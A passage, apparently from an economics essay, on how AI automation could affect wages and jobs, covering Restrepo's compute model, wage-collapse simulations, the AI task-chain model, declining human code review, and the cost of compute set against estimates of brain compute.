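| 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10²⁷ | 200,000 times | 13 |

On these figures, people still have far more compute than AI chips do. Estimates of the brain's compute differ a thousandfold, but at the present rate of growth that shifts the date of parity by only about seven years. Labour's share could be at most half at parity, and another five years of the same growth would lower the maximum to 1%. If compute grew by only 30% a year, the thousandfold difference would shift the date of parity by 26 years, so the choice of brain estimate matters more if the build-out slows.

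Restrepo's chapter gives 10¹⁸ as the upper estimate for a single human brain. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, a press account (Lichtenberg, 2026), gives it as the figure for all human brains combined. If the article's figure were right, AI chips would have overtaken humanity long ago.

The comparison probably overstates the human side. It includes children and retired people, and it counts brains around the clock, although someone who works 2,000 hours a year works less than a quarter of the time. More importantly, the brain's compute is only a stand-in for α. An employer needs only enough compute to do the job, and a good algorithm might use far less than a brain does. The inspector's hour of work took an AI copy less than two and a half minutes. But an AI that controlled robots might need more compute than a brain for some physical jobs. In the very long run, none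 of these adjustments would matter if compute came near the 10⁵⁴ operations a second that Restrepo cites as a possible limit.

### Would workers be better off?

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below what they would be in an economy without AI. A representative group of workers who moved to a zone where nobody used AI would produce what such workers produced before AI existed. If that were more than they add to the economy outside, moving them would raise total output, and in an efficient economy they would already have moved. They must therefore earn at least as much outside. In the example, they earn 1.58 instead of 0.5.

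In *Discussion*, a commentary on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers would gain. They point out that the proof starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated, and workers could lose what they have gained from that automation. (Neil Thompson of MIT is not the Thompson who gave the example of an AI that needs zinc.)

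The example shows how large that loss could be. Suppose AI can't do site work until the economy has 99,000 units of compute. By then there is so much desk work for each site worker that he earns 15.73. When AI learns to do his job, output rises fivefold and his wage falls to 1.58. He loses 90% of his pay but still earns three times what he would without AI, so the proof and the objection are both correct. Restrepo finds that wages drop suddenly like this when algorithms limit automation and compute is plentiful, but change gradually when compute is the constraint. His proof also concerns the sum of all wages, so people with some skills can lose even if workers as a group gain.

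A legal ban on AI in site work would keep the wage at 15.73, but output would be four-fifths lower than without the ban. A government could instead let AI do the work and tax the owners of compute. A tax of about 9% of their income would raise the workers' total income to its level under the ban, and the owners would still have about nine times as much as under the ban. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing out its returns. Thompson and colleagues worry that the owners of AI might become wealthy enough to gain overwhelming political power. They might then be able to block the tax, and workers might not even receive what they add to output.

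### Wages can collapse before full automation

Smith cited the model from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), but they find that wages can collapse well before machines take over the last human task.

In this model, capital, which includes compute, robots and factories, can do every task up to a level of complexity that rises over time. Where both can do a task, a unit of capital produces as much as a worker. Automation raises pay by making the work that capital does more plentiful, which makes the work that only people can do more valuable. It also lowers pay by crowding people into fewer tasks. The first effect is usually larger early on, so pay rises, but crowding eventually makes pay fall unless the stock of capital grows fast enough.

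If there are *K* units of capital and *L* workers, labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*). The remaining human tasks then need fewer people than there are, so some workers go back to tasks that capital can do, and everyone earns only what a unit of capital earns. With ten units of capital per worker, this happens when 91% of tasks are automated, even though AI still can't do the other 9%. In one of Korinek and Suh's illustrations with that much capital, wages start to fall when about 83% of tasks are automated, and they drop by about 85%.

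Korinek and Suh also simulate how wages might change as AI automates more tasks. If full automation takes twenty years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before it is complete. If it takes five years, they collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of tasks remains for humans. Wages also collapse in this case, but start to recover around the ninth year, when people have accumulated enough capital to make labour scarce again.

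So wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. If some tasks always remain for people, then with the simulations' parameters, wages grow fastest in the long run when the share of human-only tasks shrinks by about 9% a year, and they collapse if it shrinks by more than 18% a year.

These results are consistent with Restrepo's proof, because the wage after the collapse is what workers would earn with no automation. With Korinek and Suh's starting values, wages begin at about 1.4 and end at 0.5. Workers lose their gains from partial automation, which is the loss that Thompson and colleagues warn about.

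### Work that has to be human

Thompson and colleagues doubt that α is finite for every task. People watch athletes to see human beings struggle and win, and it is hard to say what amount of compute would replace that. They add that output can still grow without limit if the tasks that AI can't do are supplementary.

Whether such work is a bottleneck matters a great deal for pay. If it is, the people who do it are like site workers whom AI can never replace, and their wages keep rising with compute. Restrepo replies in his slides that sport and art have to compete with AI-generated entertainment, and that things with cultural value are unlikely to be bottlenecks. He adds that even if everyone valued some art form infinitely, it would support growing wages only for a select few. Korinek and Suh are more hopeful. They say that if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as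 those of priests and judges, wages could keep growing even after full automation became possible.

The disagreement is about how people would spend a much larger income. Thompson and colleagues note that richer consumers shift their spending towards things like healthcare, entertainment and education, which Restrepo's assumption of constant returns rules out. If consumers insisted on human providers for a large enough part of this spending, labour's share wouldn't have to fall to zero. Restrepo's therapist example gives a reason to doubt they would, but it is a thought experiment, not evidence about what patients would choose.

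### Whether compute keeps growing

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Thompson and colleagues think this leaves out the most important part of the transition, because someone has to find it worthwhile to build the compute. Chips are improving more slowly than they used to. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Better algorithms can compensate, but they also have theoretical limits. If using AI for many tasks stayed much more expensive than hiring people, investors might stop adding compute, and the economy might settle with a limited amount of it.

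They cite a study of computer vision which found that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also cite a best AI score of 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which people average 62%, but newer models have long since beaten that AI score. The build-out of computing power also hasn't slowed much so far. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But much of that growth comes from higher spending, which can't outpace the rest of the economy forever.

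In the worked example, labour's share of income depends on where the growth in compute stops. If it stops at 1,000 units, workers keep half of all income and have the best-paid jobs they could get in competition with AI. If it stops at 99,000, they earn the same wage but receive 1% of income. Labour's share becomes tiny once compute is large relative to the amount people could replace, so the result doesn't require growth without limit.

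Scarce materials are a more serious problem for the floor under wages. Thompson and colleagues point to rare earth minerals, which neither people nor AI can make more of. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource of this kind that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even if automation proceeds at its traditional pace and some tasks always remain human. Restrepo accepts that his proof about wages fails in such a case, because workers in a zone without AI would have to compete with the AI economy for land and energy. He can then show only that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce resources rises, so workers who own no such resources could still end up worse off.

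## When a human step drops out of a production chain

Restrepo's model compares people with AI one task at a time and leaves out transaction costs. But in most production, each step starts from the output of the one before. An employer who keeps one person in the middle of a run of AI work has to stop the run, check the AI's work, brief the person, wait, and start the AI again. These costs depend on the neighbouring steps, and they can lead the employer to replace a person with AI even at a step the person does more cheaply.

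### AI chains

In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm that has to complete a fixed sequence of steps to produce anything. Each step can be done in one of three ways. In a manual step, a person works without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks the result. In an automated step, AI does the work and passes its output straight to another AI step without a person checking it.

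Automated steps occur only inside an AI chain, a run of consecutive AI steps in which a person checks only the last output. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. She could have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft the report, and then check only the report.

The model measures cost in human time. Suppose the last output takes *c* minutes to check and the AI succeeds at the steps with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, independently of one another. The chain succeeds only if every step does, and after a failure the AI runs the whole chain again and the person checks again. On average this takes 1/(*q*₁ × … × *q*ₙ) attempts, so the expected human time is

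*c* / (*q*₁ × … × *q*ₙ).

The chain needs one check no matter how many steps it has, though each added step lowers its chance of success. If a person takes over a step in the middle, the chain splits in two, and each part needs its own check.

### Losing a step that a person does better

Suppose a production chain has three steps, and the output of each takes 10 minutes to check. AI has a 0.95 probability of success at the first and third steps and 0.8 at the middle one. A person could do the middle step in 12 minutes but would need 30 minutes for each of the others. If the firm considers the middle step alone, it should keep the person, because using AI would take 10/0.8 = 12.5 minutes of checking on average. If it considers the whole sequence, it should use AI for the middle step too.

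| Arrangement | Expected human time |
|---|---|
| AI does all three steps, with a check after each | 33.6 minutes |
| A person does the middle step, AI does the others | 33.1 minutes |
| AI does the first two steps as a chain, then the third | 23.7 minutes |
| AI does all three steps as one chain | 13.9 minutes |

The single chain saves the 12 minutes of manual work and one check of about 10.5 minutes, and adds only about 3 minutes for extra failed attempts. The person would lose the step even if they could do it instantly, because the checks on either side of it would still take 21 minutes. AI could also be much worse at the middle step and still take it over. The single chain takes the least time until AI's success rate at that step falls to about 34%. At that rate, having AI do the step on its own would require 30 minutes of checking, compared with 12 minutes of work for the person.

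Demirer and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a person working alone takes less time than a person using AI at two of the three steps. The first step takes 25 minutes by hand and 26.3 minutes of human time with AI. The second takes 6 minutes by hand, but AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time and would need 11.7 minutes of checking. AI is better at the third. Choosing the faster option for each step separately takes 35.4 minutes of human time in total, while having AI do all three as one chain takes 15.6. The second step wouldn't be worth adding to a chain with the third alone. AI takes over the second step because it lies between two steps that are worth joining.

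For any step that a person does more cheaply than AI, however large the difference, some combination of neighbouring steps would make it cheapest for the firm to give the step to AI. Once AI does the step, making AI more reliable at it or at the steps next to it never leads the firm to give it back to the person. The proofs of both results cover three adjacent steps, with the rest of the workflow held fixed.

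Demirer and colleagues describe this as overturning comparative advantage. Ricardo's theorem is still correct, but it assumes each party can make each good separately, at a cost that doesn't depend on who makes the other. Hotdogs and buns meet this condition, but the middle step of a chain doesn't, because its cost depends on who does the steps around it. If the whole chain counts as one good, the theorem applies again, but people then have to compete for the whole chain or for the job of checking it.

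The formula treats running the AI as free, which suits a flat subscription better than paid computing time. It also assumes that a final check takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one, and that it reveals earlier mistakes, though a polished report built on the wrong data might pass a ten-minute check. Demirer and colleagues argue that chains would still be worthwhile if each added step lengthened the check, as long as the extra checking took less time than doing the step separately. In the three-step example, the person keeps the middle step only if each added step lengthens the final check by more than about 7 minutes.

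The assumption about failed attempts may be harder to defend. The formula gives every retry the same chance of success as the first attempt, so an AI that succeeds 80% of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average. If it instead fails on the same fifth of cases every time, retrying doesn't help, and somebody else has to do those cases. An employer might then keep people for those cases after removing them from the routine work.

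### The order of steps and sudden changes

A chain can only include neighbouring steps, so the order of the work matters as well as its content. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, a workflow has two steps at which AI succeeds 70% of the time and two at which it succeeds 30% of the time. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best without AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two easier steps are next to each other, AI does both as a chain and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. Counting the steps AI can do would give the same result in both cases.

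Steady improvement in AI can also suddenly change who does the work. Demirer and colleagues consider a step that is hard for AI, which takes a person 6 minutes, followed by an easy one, which takes a person 8. AI quality runs from 0 to 1. AI's success rate equals its quality on the easy step and the eleventh power of its quality on the hard step. Below a quality of 0.5, people do both steps. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy step, and total human time falls slowly from 14 minutes to 10.3. Above 0.92, AI does both steps as a chain, and the total falls to 4 minutes as quality reaches 1. Just above the 0.92 threshold, a small improvement in AI saves almost thirty times as much human time as the same improvement just below it.

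At that threshold, AI succeeds at the hard step only about 42% of the time. The person could still do it in 6 minutes, while having AI do it alone would take more than 8 minutes of checking. So a person can keep a step through a long period of AI progress and then lose it while still better at it. The fact that a person has kept the step so far is weak evidence that they will keep it after the next improvement.

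### Do firms use AI in chains?

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on O*NET, a US government database that breaks more than 850 occupations into about 18,000 tasks. Human annotators had already judged which of these tasks a language model could speed up by at least half. To find out which tasks people actually give to AI, they used Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches millions of conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to O*NET tasks. About 13% of the tasks counted as done by AI.

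O*NET doesn't record the order in which people do their tasks, so Demirer and colleagues asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They also used a catalogue of business processes in which practitioners had recorded the order of 13,482 steps in 525 groups. They had to transfer the AI labels to these steps from the most similar O*NET tasks, and only 4% of the steps were labelled as done by AI.

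If firms use chains, AI steps should come in consecutive runs. The average run was 1.45 tasks long in the occupations and 1.16 steps long in the business processes. Both averages were higher than when the researchers shuffled the steps at random, but they are still so low that most chains would contain a single step, even if every run were a real chain.

The model also implies that AI is more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring ones. To test this, Demirer and colleagues compared similar tasks in different occupations. AI was about 11 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the task just before or after it. The difference shrank to 4 to 6 points when they compared only tasks within the same family of occupations or the same type of activity. In these narrower comparisons, tasks two places away made no detectable difference.

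The final prediction is that AI will do less of the work when the steps it could do are scattered. In the business processes, when these steps were one standard deviation more scattered, the share of steps done by AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower. For occupations, Demirer and colleagues report no significant effect in the October 2026 version, although an earlier abstract listed this prediction among those the evidence supported at the level of jobs.

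The generated task order is the weakest part of the tests. The researchers tried ten other prompts, and the main results held under all of them. The average rank correlation between the orders was 0.6, which means that two prompts gave the same order for about 80% of task pairs. But the prompts could all share a mistake. If GPT-5-mini tends to put similar tasks together, such as writing tasks, runs of AI work will appear even if people switch back and forth during the day. Demirer and colleagues report that their method recovers known orders "to a substantial degree" in the business processes and in logs of real work. The test on neighbouring tasks depends on the generated order, because the documented business processes contained too few suitable steps to repeat it. The first and third tests also work on those processes, so they don't depend on the generated order.

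A conversation with Claude about a task also shows only that someone used AI for it, not that AI passed its output to the next step without a check, as in the model. The tests therefore support the idea that AI work clusters, and are consistent with chains, but they don't show an unchecked handover. Demirer and colleagues describe the results as associations rather than causal effects.

### Hand-offs and waiting

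The transaction cost in the crossover condition includes handing work over as well as checking it. When work passes from one worker to another, someone has to explain what has been done and what state the output is in. In the long-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model, the firm can redraw the boundaries between jobs, and it pays the worker's full wage for hand-off time at each boundary. In one example, three specialists would cost the firm 9 units of wages if hand-offs took no time, and 18.5 with hand-off time included. Merging the first two jobs lowers the total to 18, even though the firm must then pay one worker for both sets of skills.

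They use this to explain why professors wipe their own boards. A cheaper worker has the comparative advantage in wiping boards, but the lecture would have to stop while the professor found someone and told them what to do, and that would cost more than it saved.

In an economy with a superintelligence, people would be the cheaper workers. Smith's secretary keeps her job because typing comes in batches large enough to be worth handing over. When small tasks come up in the middle of other work, the AI does better to do them itself. Putting a person between two stretches of AI work requires two hand-offs, one to give the person the work and one to return it. Coordinating copies of an AI takes effort too, but the copies can at least pass on a complete record of what they did.

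Waiting for a person can delay a process far more than the work itself. Suppose a process has nine AI steps that take a minute each and one human step that takes eight hours, perhaps because the person is asleep or has a queue. The human step accounts for 98% of the 489 minutes the process takes. Making the AI steps instantaneous would save less than 2% of that time. If AI took over the human step and did it in a minute, the whole process would take ten minutes, making it about 49 times faster.

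The cost of waiting for a person depends on what the delay holds up. The AI's compute can work on something else in the meantime, and the firm can run many processes in parallel. An eight-hour delay to a $1 million shipment financed at 10% a year costs about $91 in interest, so a person whose work saves more than that is still worth waiting for. But if each round of work needs the result of the last, as in much research and design, delays add up. In a month of continuous work, the firm could complete 88 rounds with the person and 4,320 without. If a competitor had removed the human step, no wage cut would make up for that difference.

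### Why people may be worth more for a while

Demirer and colleagues explain how AI absorbs a human step. In a related model, partial automation can make the remaining human steps more valuable. The model goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this theory, one bad component can ruin everything else. A Substack post by aleximas, *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives everyday examples, such as a drummer who is mostly on the beat and a programmer whose code only partly works.

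The economists Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. They find that labour income can rise under partial automation, because good machine work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. They conclude that counting the tasks in a job that AI can do will overstate how many people lose their work.

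Suppose a product needs four tasks, and the quality of each task equals the number of hours a worker spends on it. A worker with eight hours spends two on each, and output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A machine with a quality of only 1 is half as good as the worker at any task. But if it takes over one task, the worker can spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three, and output rises to about 19. As machines improve, the firm automates more tasks, until the worker spends all eight hours on the last one.

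| Machine quality | Output if a person keeps one task | Output if machines do all four | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 6 | 1,728 | 1,296 | 432 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 10,000 | −2,000 |

The most an employer would pay the person rises ninefold as machine quality improves from 2 to 6, then falls to zero by the time machines match the quality of a person who does only this task all day. Beyond that point, having the person do the task lowers output, because the same multiplication that made good human work valuable now increases the loss from human work that is worse than a machine's.

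The O-ring argument therefore gives good reason to expect people to stay in a production chain only while they are better than AI at something in it. It would not apply to a superintelligence, because people would no longer be better at anything. The example also suggests that high and rising pay for the last human tasks would not mean those tasks were safe from automation.

### What it would take to remove the checker

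The chain model assumes there is always a person at the end, since Demirer and colleagues define a chain so that a human checks its last output. But the formula implies that as AI becomes more reliable, this person has less and less to do per step. If every step has the same failure rate, human time per step is lowest when the number of steps is roughly one divided by that rate. With a ten-minute check, the results are as follows.

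| Failure rate per step | Best length of chain | Human time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 steps | 2.9 minutes |
| 1% | about 100 steps | 16 seconds |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 steps | 1.6 seconds |

Ten minutes is probably too short to meaningfully check a thousand steps of work, so the last row likely understates how much people would do. Even so, output can grow enormously while the number of human checkers stays about the same.

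For AI to replace this last person as well, checking by AI has to be good enough that a human check isn't worth its cost. Suppose the AI checker has passed an output. Let *e* be the chance that the output is still wrong, *d* the share of such errors that a person would catch, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *k* the cost of the human check, including the delay. A firm that cares only about expected profit drops the person if

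*e* × *d* × *L* < *k*.

If one output in 1,000 is still wrong after an AI checks it, a person catches half of these errors, and each error costs $10,000, then a human check is worth $5 per output. At $60 an hour, ten minutes of checking costs $10, so the firm drops it. If an error costs $1 million, the check is worth $500 and the person stays. If the AI checker improves until only one output in a million is wrong, an error has to cost more than $20 million before the same human check pays. People would then check very little besides the work that could do the most damage.

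The firm also has to know that *e* is low. To be 95% confident that fewer than one output in 1,000 is wrong, it needs about 3,000 consecutive correct outputs, each checked by someone who would notice an error. It needs about 3 million to be equally confident that fewer than one in a million is wrong. This is a reason to keep people for a while even if the AI checker is excellent. The reason weakens if the work becomes too difficult for people to follow, because *d* then approaches zero and the human check is worth nothing, however large the possible loss.

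The best argument for a human checker may be that copies of one AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI checker misses 10% of errors. Three equally good but independent checkers would together miss 0.1%, but three copies that miss the same errors would still miss 10%. Adding a person who misses 30% of errors, independently of the AI, would reduce the share missed from 10% to 3%. So a person can add more than another copy of the AI, even if the person is a worse checker. This protects the human step only as long as people are the cheapest source of independent judgement. A firm might get the same benefit from an AI that another company had trained on different data, though the two systems could still share some errors.

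Legal liability can keep people in a chain for reasons that have little to do with the quality of their checks. If the law requires a licensed engineer to sign off on a bridge, the engineer stays no matter how cheap and accurate the AI is. Ordinary liability for damage has a weaker effect. The firm has to pay *L*, but it can reduce that bill by using whichever checker misses fewer errors, and an insurer might come to prefer the AI. Liability also doesn't guarantee careful checking, because someone who has to approve a thousand outputs a day may sign them without reading them.

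### Human reviewers in software companies

Software is the best place to look for human steps dropping out of production, because programmers use AI heavily and companies keep detailed records of who checked what. A programmer usually submits changes as a pull request, and a colleague reviews them before the company adds them to its code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Developers who used AI submitted about twice as many pull requests as before.

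The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold from early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The company covered the shortfall mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
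| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that no other person looked at rose from 11% to 32%. But there were three times as many pull requests, so people still reviewed more than twice as many as before. This resembles Restrepo's site workers, who all keep working while AI does more and more of the work around them.

After the announcement, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, which is consistent with a queue. Late in the period, the company began letting AI reviewers approve some changes without human review.

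This doesn't seem to have caused the company any obvious harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed and the rate of quick follow-up fixes both stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss security incidents and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. So nobody knows whether *e* × *d* × *L* was smaller than *k* for the third of changes that people stopped checking. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and an unusual enthusiasm for AI, so other firms may be slower to remove reviewers.

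Spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. That is still small compared with a programmer's salary, but a firm that paid for every failed attempt would want shorter chains than the formula gives.

Human review is also declining in AI research itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests each quarter. By the end of the period, 17% of accepted pull requests showed traces of AI use. These were less likely than the rest to have been formally reviewed by another person, typically by about 8 percentage points, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor because a small number of very active people account for it. Among what the paper calls fleet operators,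 apparently the 42 contributors who each had at least 300 pull requests accepted in a single quarter, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before any detectable AI use, to below 30%.

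## Energy and hardware limits on the cost of AI work

Whether a firm keeps a person or starts another AI copy depends on the price of compute. That price can't fall forever, because chips use electricity and physics sets a minimum energy for most kinds of computing. But a limit delays the point at which another copy becomes cheaper than a person only if it makes AI work more expensive relative to human work. If a shortage doubled the price of compute and also doubled the cost of living and the cost of dealing with people, that point would not change.

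### The energy a person needs

A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky notes, and the brain uses about 20 of them. An employer who wants the brain's work has to support the whole body, including while it sleeps. That takes 2.4 kilowatt-hours of food energy a day, or 0.3 for each hour of an eight-hour working day. The figure per hour worked is higher over a lifetime, because people also eat as children, at weekends and in retirement. Someone who lives for 80 years and works 2,000 hours a year for 40 of them eats about 0.9 kilowatt-hours for every hour worked.

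Growing food takes far more energy than the food contains. Suppose a hectare yields four tonnes of grain a year, roughly the world average for cereals, and each kilogram contains 15 megajoules. The hectare then supplies food energy at an average rate of 1,900 watts, enough for 19 people using 100 watts each, so each person needs about 530 square metres. If the land receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, growing one person's food takes about 105 kilowatts of sunlight. Real diets need more land, since they include meat and vegetables and some food goes to waste.

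Yudkowsky's estimate that humanity needs 800 gigawatts counts only the energy that human bodies use. Growing enough grain to feed everyone would take about 840 terawatts of sunlight. That is about a thousand times as much, but still only about half a percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

Solar panels that turn 20% of sunlight into electricity would produce 21 kilowatts on one person's 530 square metres, enough to run 30 H100 chips at 700 watts each. A shortage of sunlit land would make both human and AI work more expensive, but it would probably hurt people more, unless replacing one person took more than about 30 chips.

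### How much compute matches a brain

Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need to do a person's job. Estimates usually start from the brain, because it shows that some amount of compute is enough. One of Restrepo's sources for his brain figures is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), which draws on conversations with more than 30 experts. It measures compute in FLOP per second, where one FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers.

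Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP to compute each signal's effect, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for the whole brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

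Carlsmith checked this range against computer models that do part of the brain's work. Image-recognition networks do something like a small part of the visual cortex's job, and scaling them up to the whole brain gives 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Scaling up networks that predict the retina's output gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. He treats the retina figures as only weak evidence that his range is too low, because these networks may use far more compute than the retina's job requires. He also warns that he isn't a neuroscientist, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

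Carlsmith argues that studying the brain can show how much computing power is enough to do what the brain does, though a better design might need less.

*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) lowers the estimate to 10¹⁴ by assuming fewer signals and one FLOP for each, and treats even that as generous. It argues that a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write the same method directly for a chip, without simulating neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers with far less work than it needs to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. The essay gives a 75% chance that, after a few years of work on the algorithms, one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The median estimate from 108 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷,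 for a less demanding standard of human-level AI.

Learning is the strongest reason to doubt the low figure. Carlsmith calls it a significant source of uncertainty because changes inside synapses may need more computation than the signals do. This uncertainty matters less for a firm that runs thousands of identical copies of a trained system than for one that needs each copy to learn its job separately.

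### What a human-equivalent hour would cost

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the figures needed to turn these estimates into prices. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in August 2023. It performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision and has a useful life of about five years. American industrial customers paid about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip runs continuously for its whole life, it costs 68 cents an hour and its electricity 7 cents, for a total of 75 cents.

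| FLOP per second needed to replace a person | Who gives this figure | Power | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Carlsmith, low end of main range | 7 watts | 0.75 cents |
| 10¹⁴ | *Thoughts on hardware* | 70 watts | 7.5 cents |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith, probably enough | 700 watts | 75 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith, high end of main range | 70 kilowatts | $75 |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Metaculus median | 210 kilowatts | $226 |
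| 10²¹ | Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 700 megawatts | $754,000 |

These costs leave out cooling, networking, buildings, idle time and the owner's profit, so the full cost of compute is higher, but chips newer than the H100 do more work per watt. Errors of this kind might change the result by a factor of two or three, which is small next to the ten-thousandfold spread in Carlsmith's main range.

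In the earlier example of the inspector, an hour of subsistence cost $1 and dealing with the worker cost 20 cents, so replacing the worker saved money once the replacement cost less than $1.20 an hour. With 2023 hardware, $1.20 buys an hour of computing at about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the replacement needs only the low end of the range, hardware became cheap enough years ago, but if it needs 10¹⁷, hardware is still about 63 times too expensive. The 1.6 × 10¹⁵ threshold is so close to Carlsmith's central figure that we can't tell from his estimate whether hardware is already cheap enough. Raising subsistence to $5 an hour would move the threshold only to about 7 × 10¹⁵.

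If the low end of the brain estimate is right, people still have jobs because nobody has written the software to replace them. Once someone did, existing chips could run it for less than a person needs to live on, and in Restrepo's model wages would drop suddenly. If the high end is right, firms would automate each worker's tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute. The brain estimate therefore affects both when automation would happen and how much warning workers would get.

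Even at the high end, the wait could be short. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of AI performance by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a 63-fold fall would take less than four years. Ho and colleagues report that the energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled every 2.7 years. If only hardware improved, and the price of compute halved at that pace, the same fall would take about 16 years. If the true requirement were 10²¹, the price would have to fall more than 600,000-fold, and people could keep their jobs for a very long time.

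Training a system is a separate cost from running it, but the training cost per copy falls as the number of copies grows. If a developer spent $10 billion on training and then ran 20 million copies around the clock for a year, training would add about 6 cents to the cost of each copy-hour. With only 20,000 copies, it would add about $57.

### Memory

A chip that performs enough operations may still lack the memory to store what the AI has learned. Carlsmith mentions Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation, which would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every step.

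The essay *Brain Efficiency* argues that brains are hard to beat mainly because of memory. It estimates that a 2021 graphics chip is fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's own speed, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. An operator would therefore need about 1,000 chips to run one copy, which would cost $750 an hour at the H100's price of 75 cents an hour. But the same chips could run about 1,000 copies at once, which brings the cost back to 75 cents an hour per copy.

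Moving the data also takes energy. *Brain Efficiency* calculates that reading every connection strength from a chip's memory 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, compared with 10 watts for the brain. If 1,000 copies used the same connection strengths, one reading could serve them all, and each copy's share would be 300 watts. Copies that had each learned different things couldn't share readings. Memory access therefore adds much more to the cost per worker for a few specialised AIs than for a large identical workforce. That would help people in unusual jobs, unless many small employers rented the same copies from one provider.

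*Thoughts on hardware* disputes the size of the problem, arguing that the brain holds at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, of incompressible learned information. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that each synapse stores roughly 5 bits, which comes to more than 60 terabytes for 100 trillion synapses, 5,000 times as much. The smaller amount would fit in the memory of a gaming graphics card, while the larger would fill the memory of nearly 800 H100s.

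### Physical limits on computing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it leaves the same result whichever it was, so the lost information has to go into the surroundings, where it appears as heat. The least heat this can release is

*k* × *T* × ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature it comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A computer with the brain's 20 watts could therefore erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

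A useful operation erases more than one bit. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of the longer study, the limit for 20 watts falls to about 10²¹ operations a second at 8-bit precision, and to about 10¹⁹ with today's designs for multiplying circuits. Even the lower figure is 10,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. Landauer's limit therefore allows a machine to match the brain on far less power than a human body uses, so it gives people almost no protection from competition with machines.

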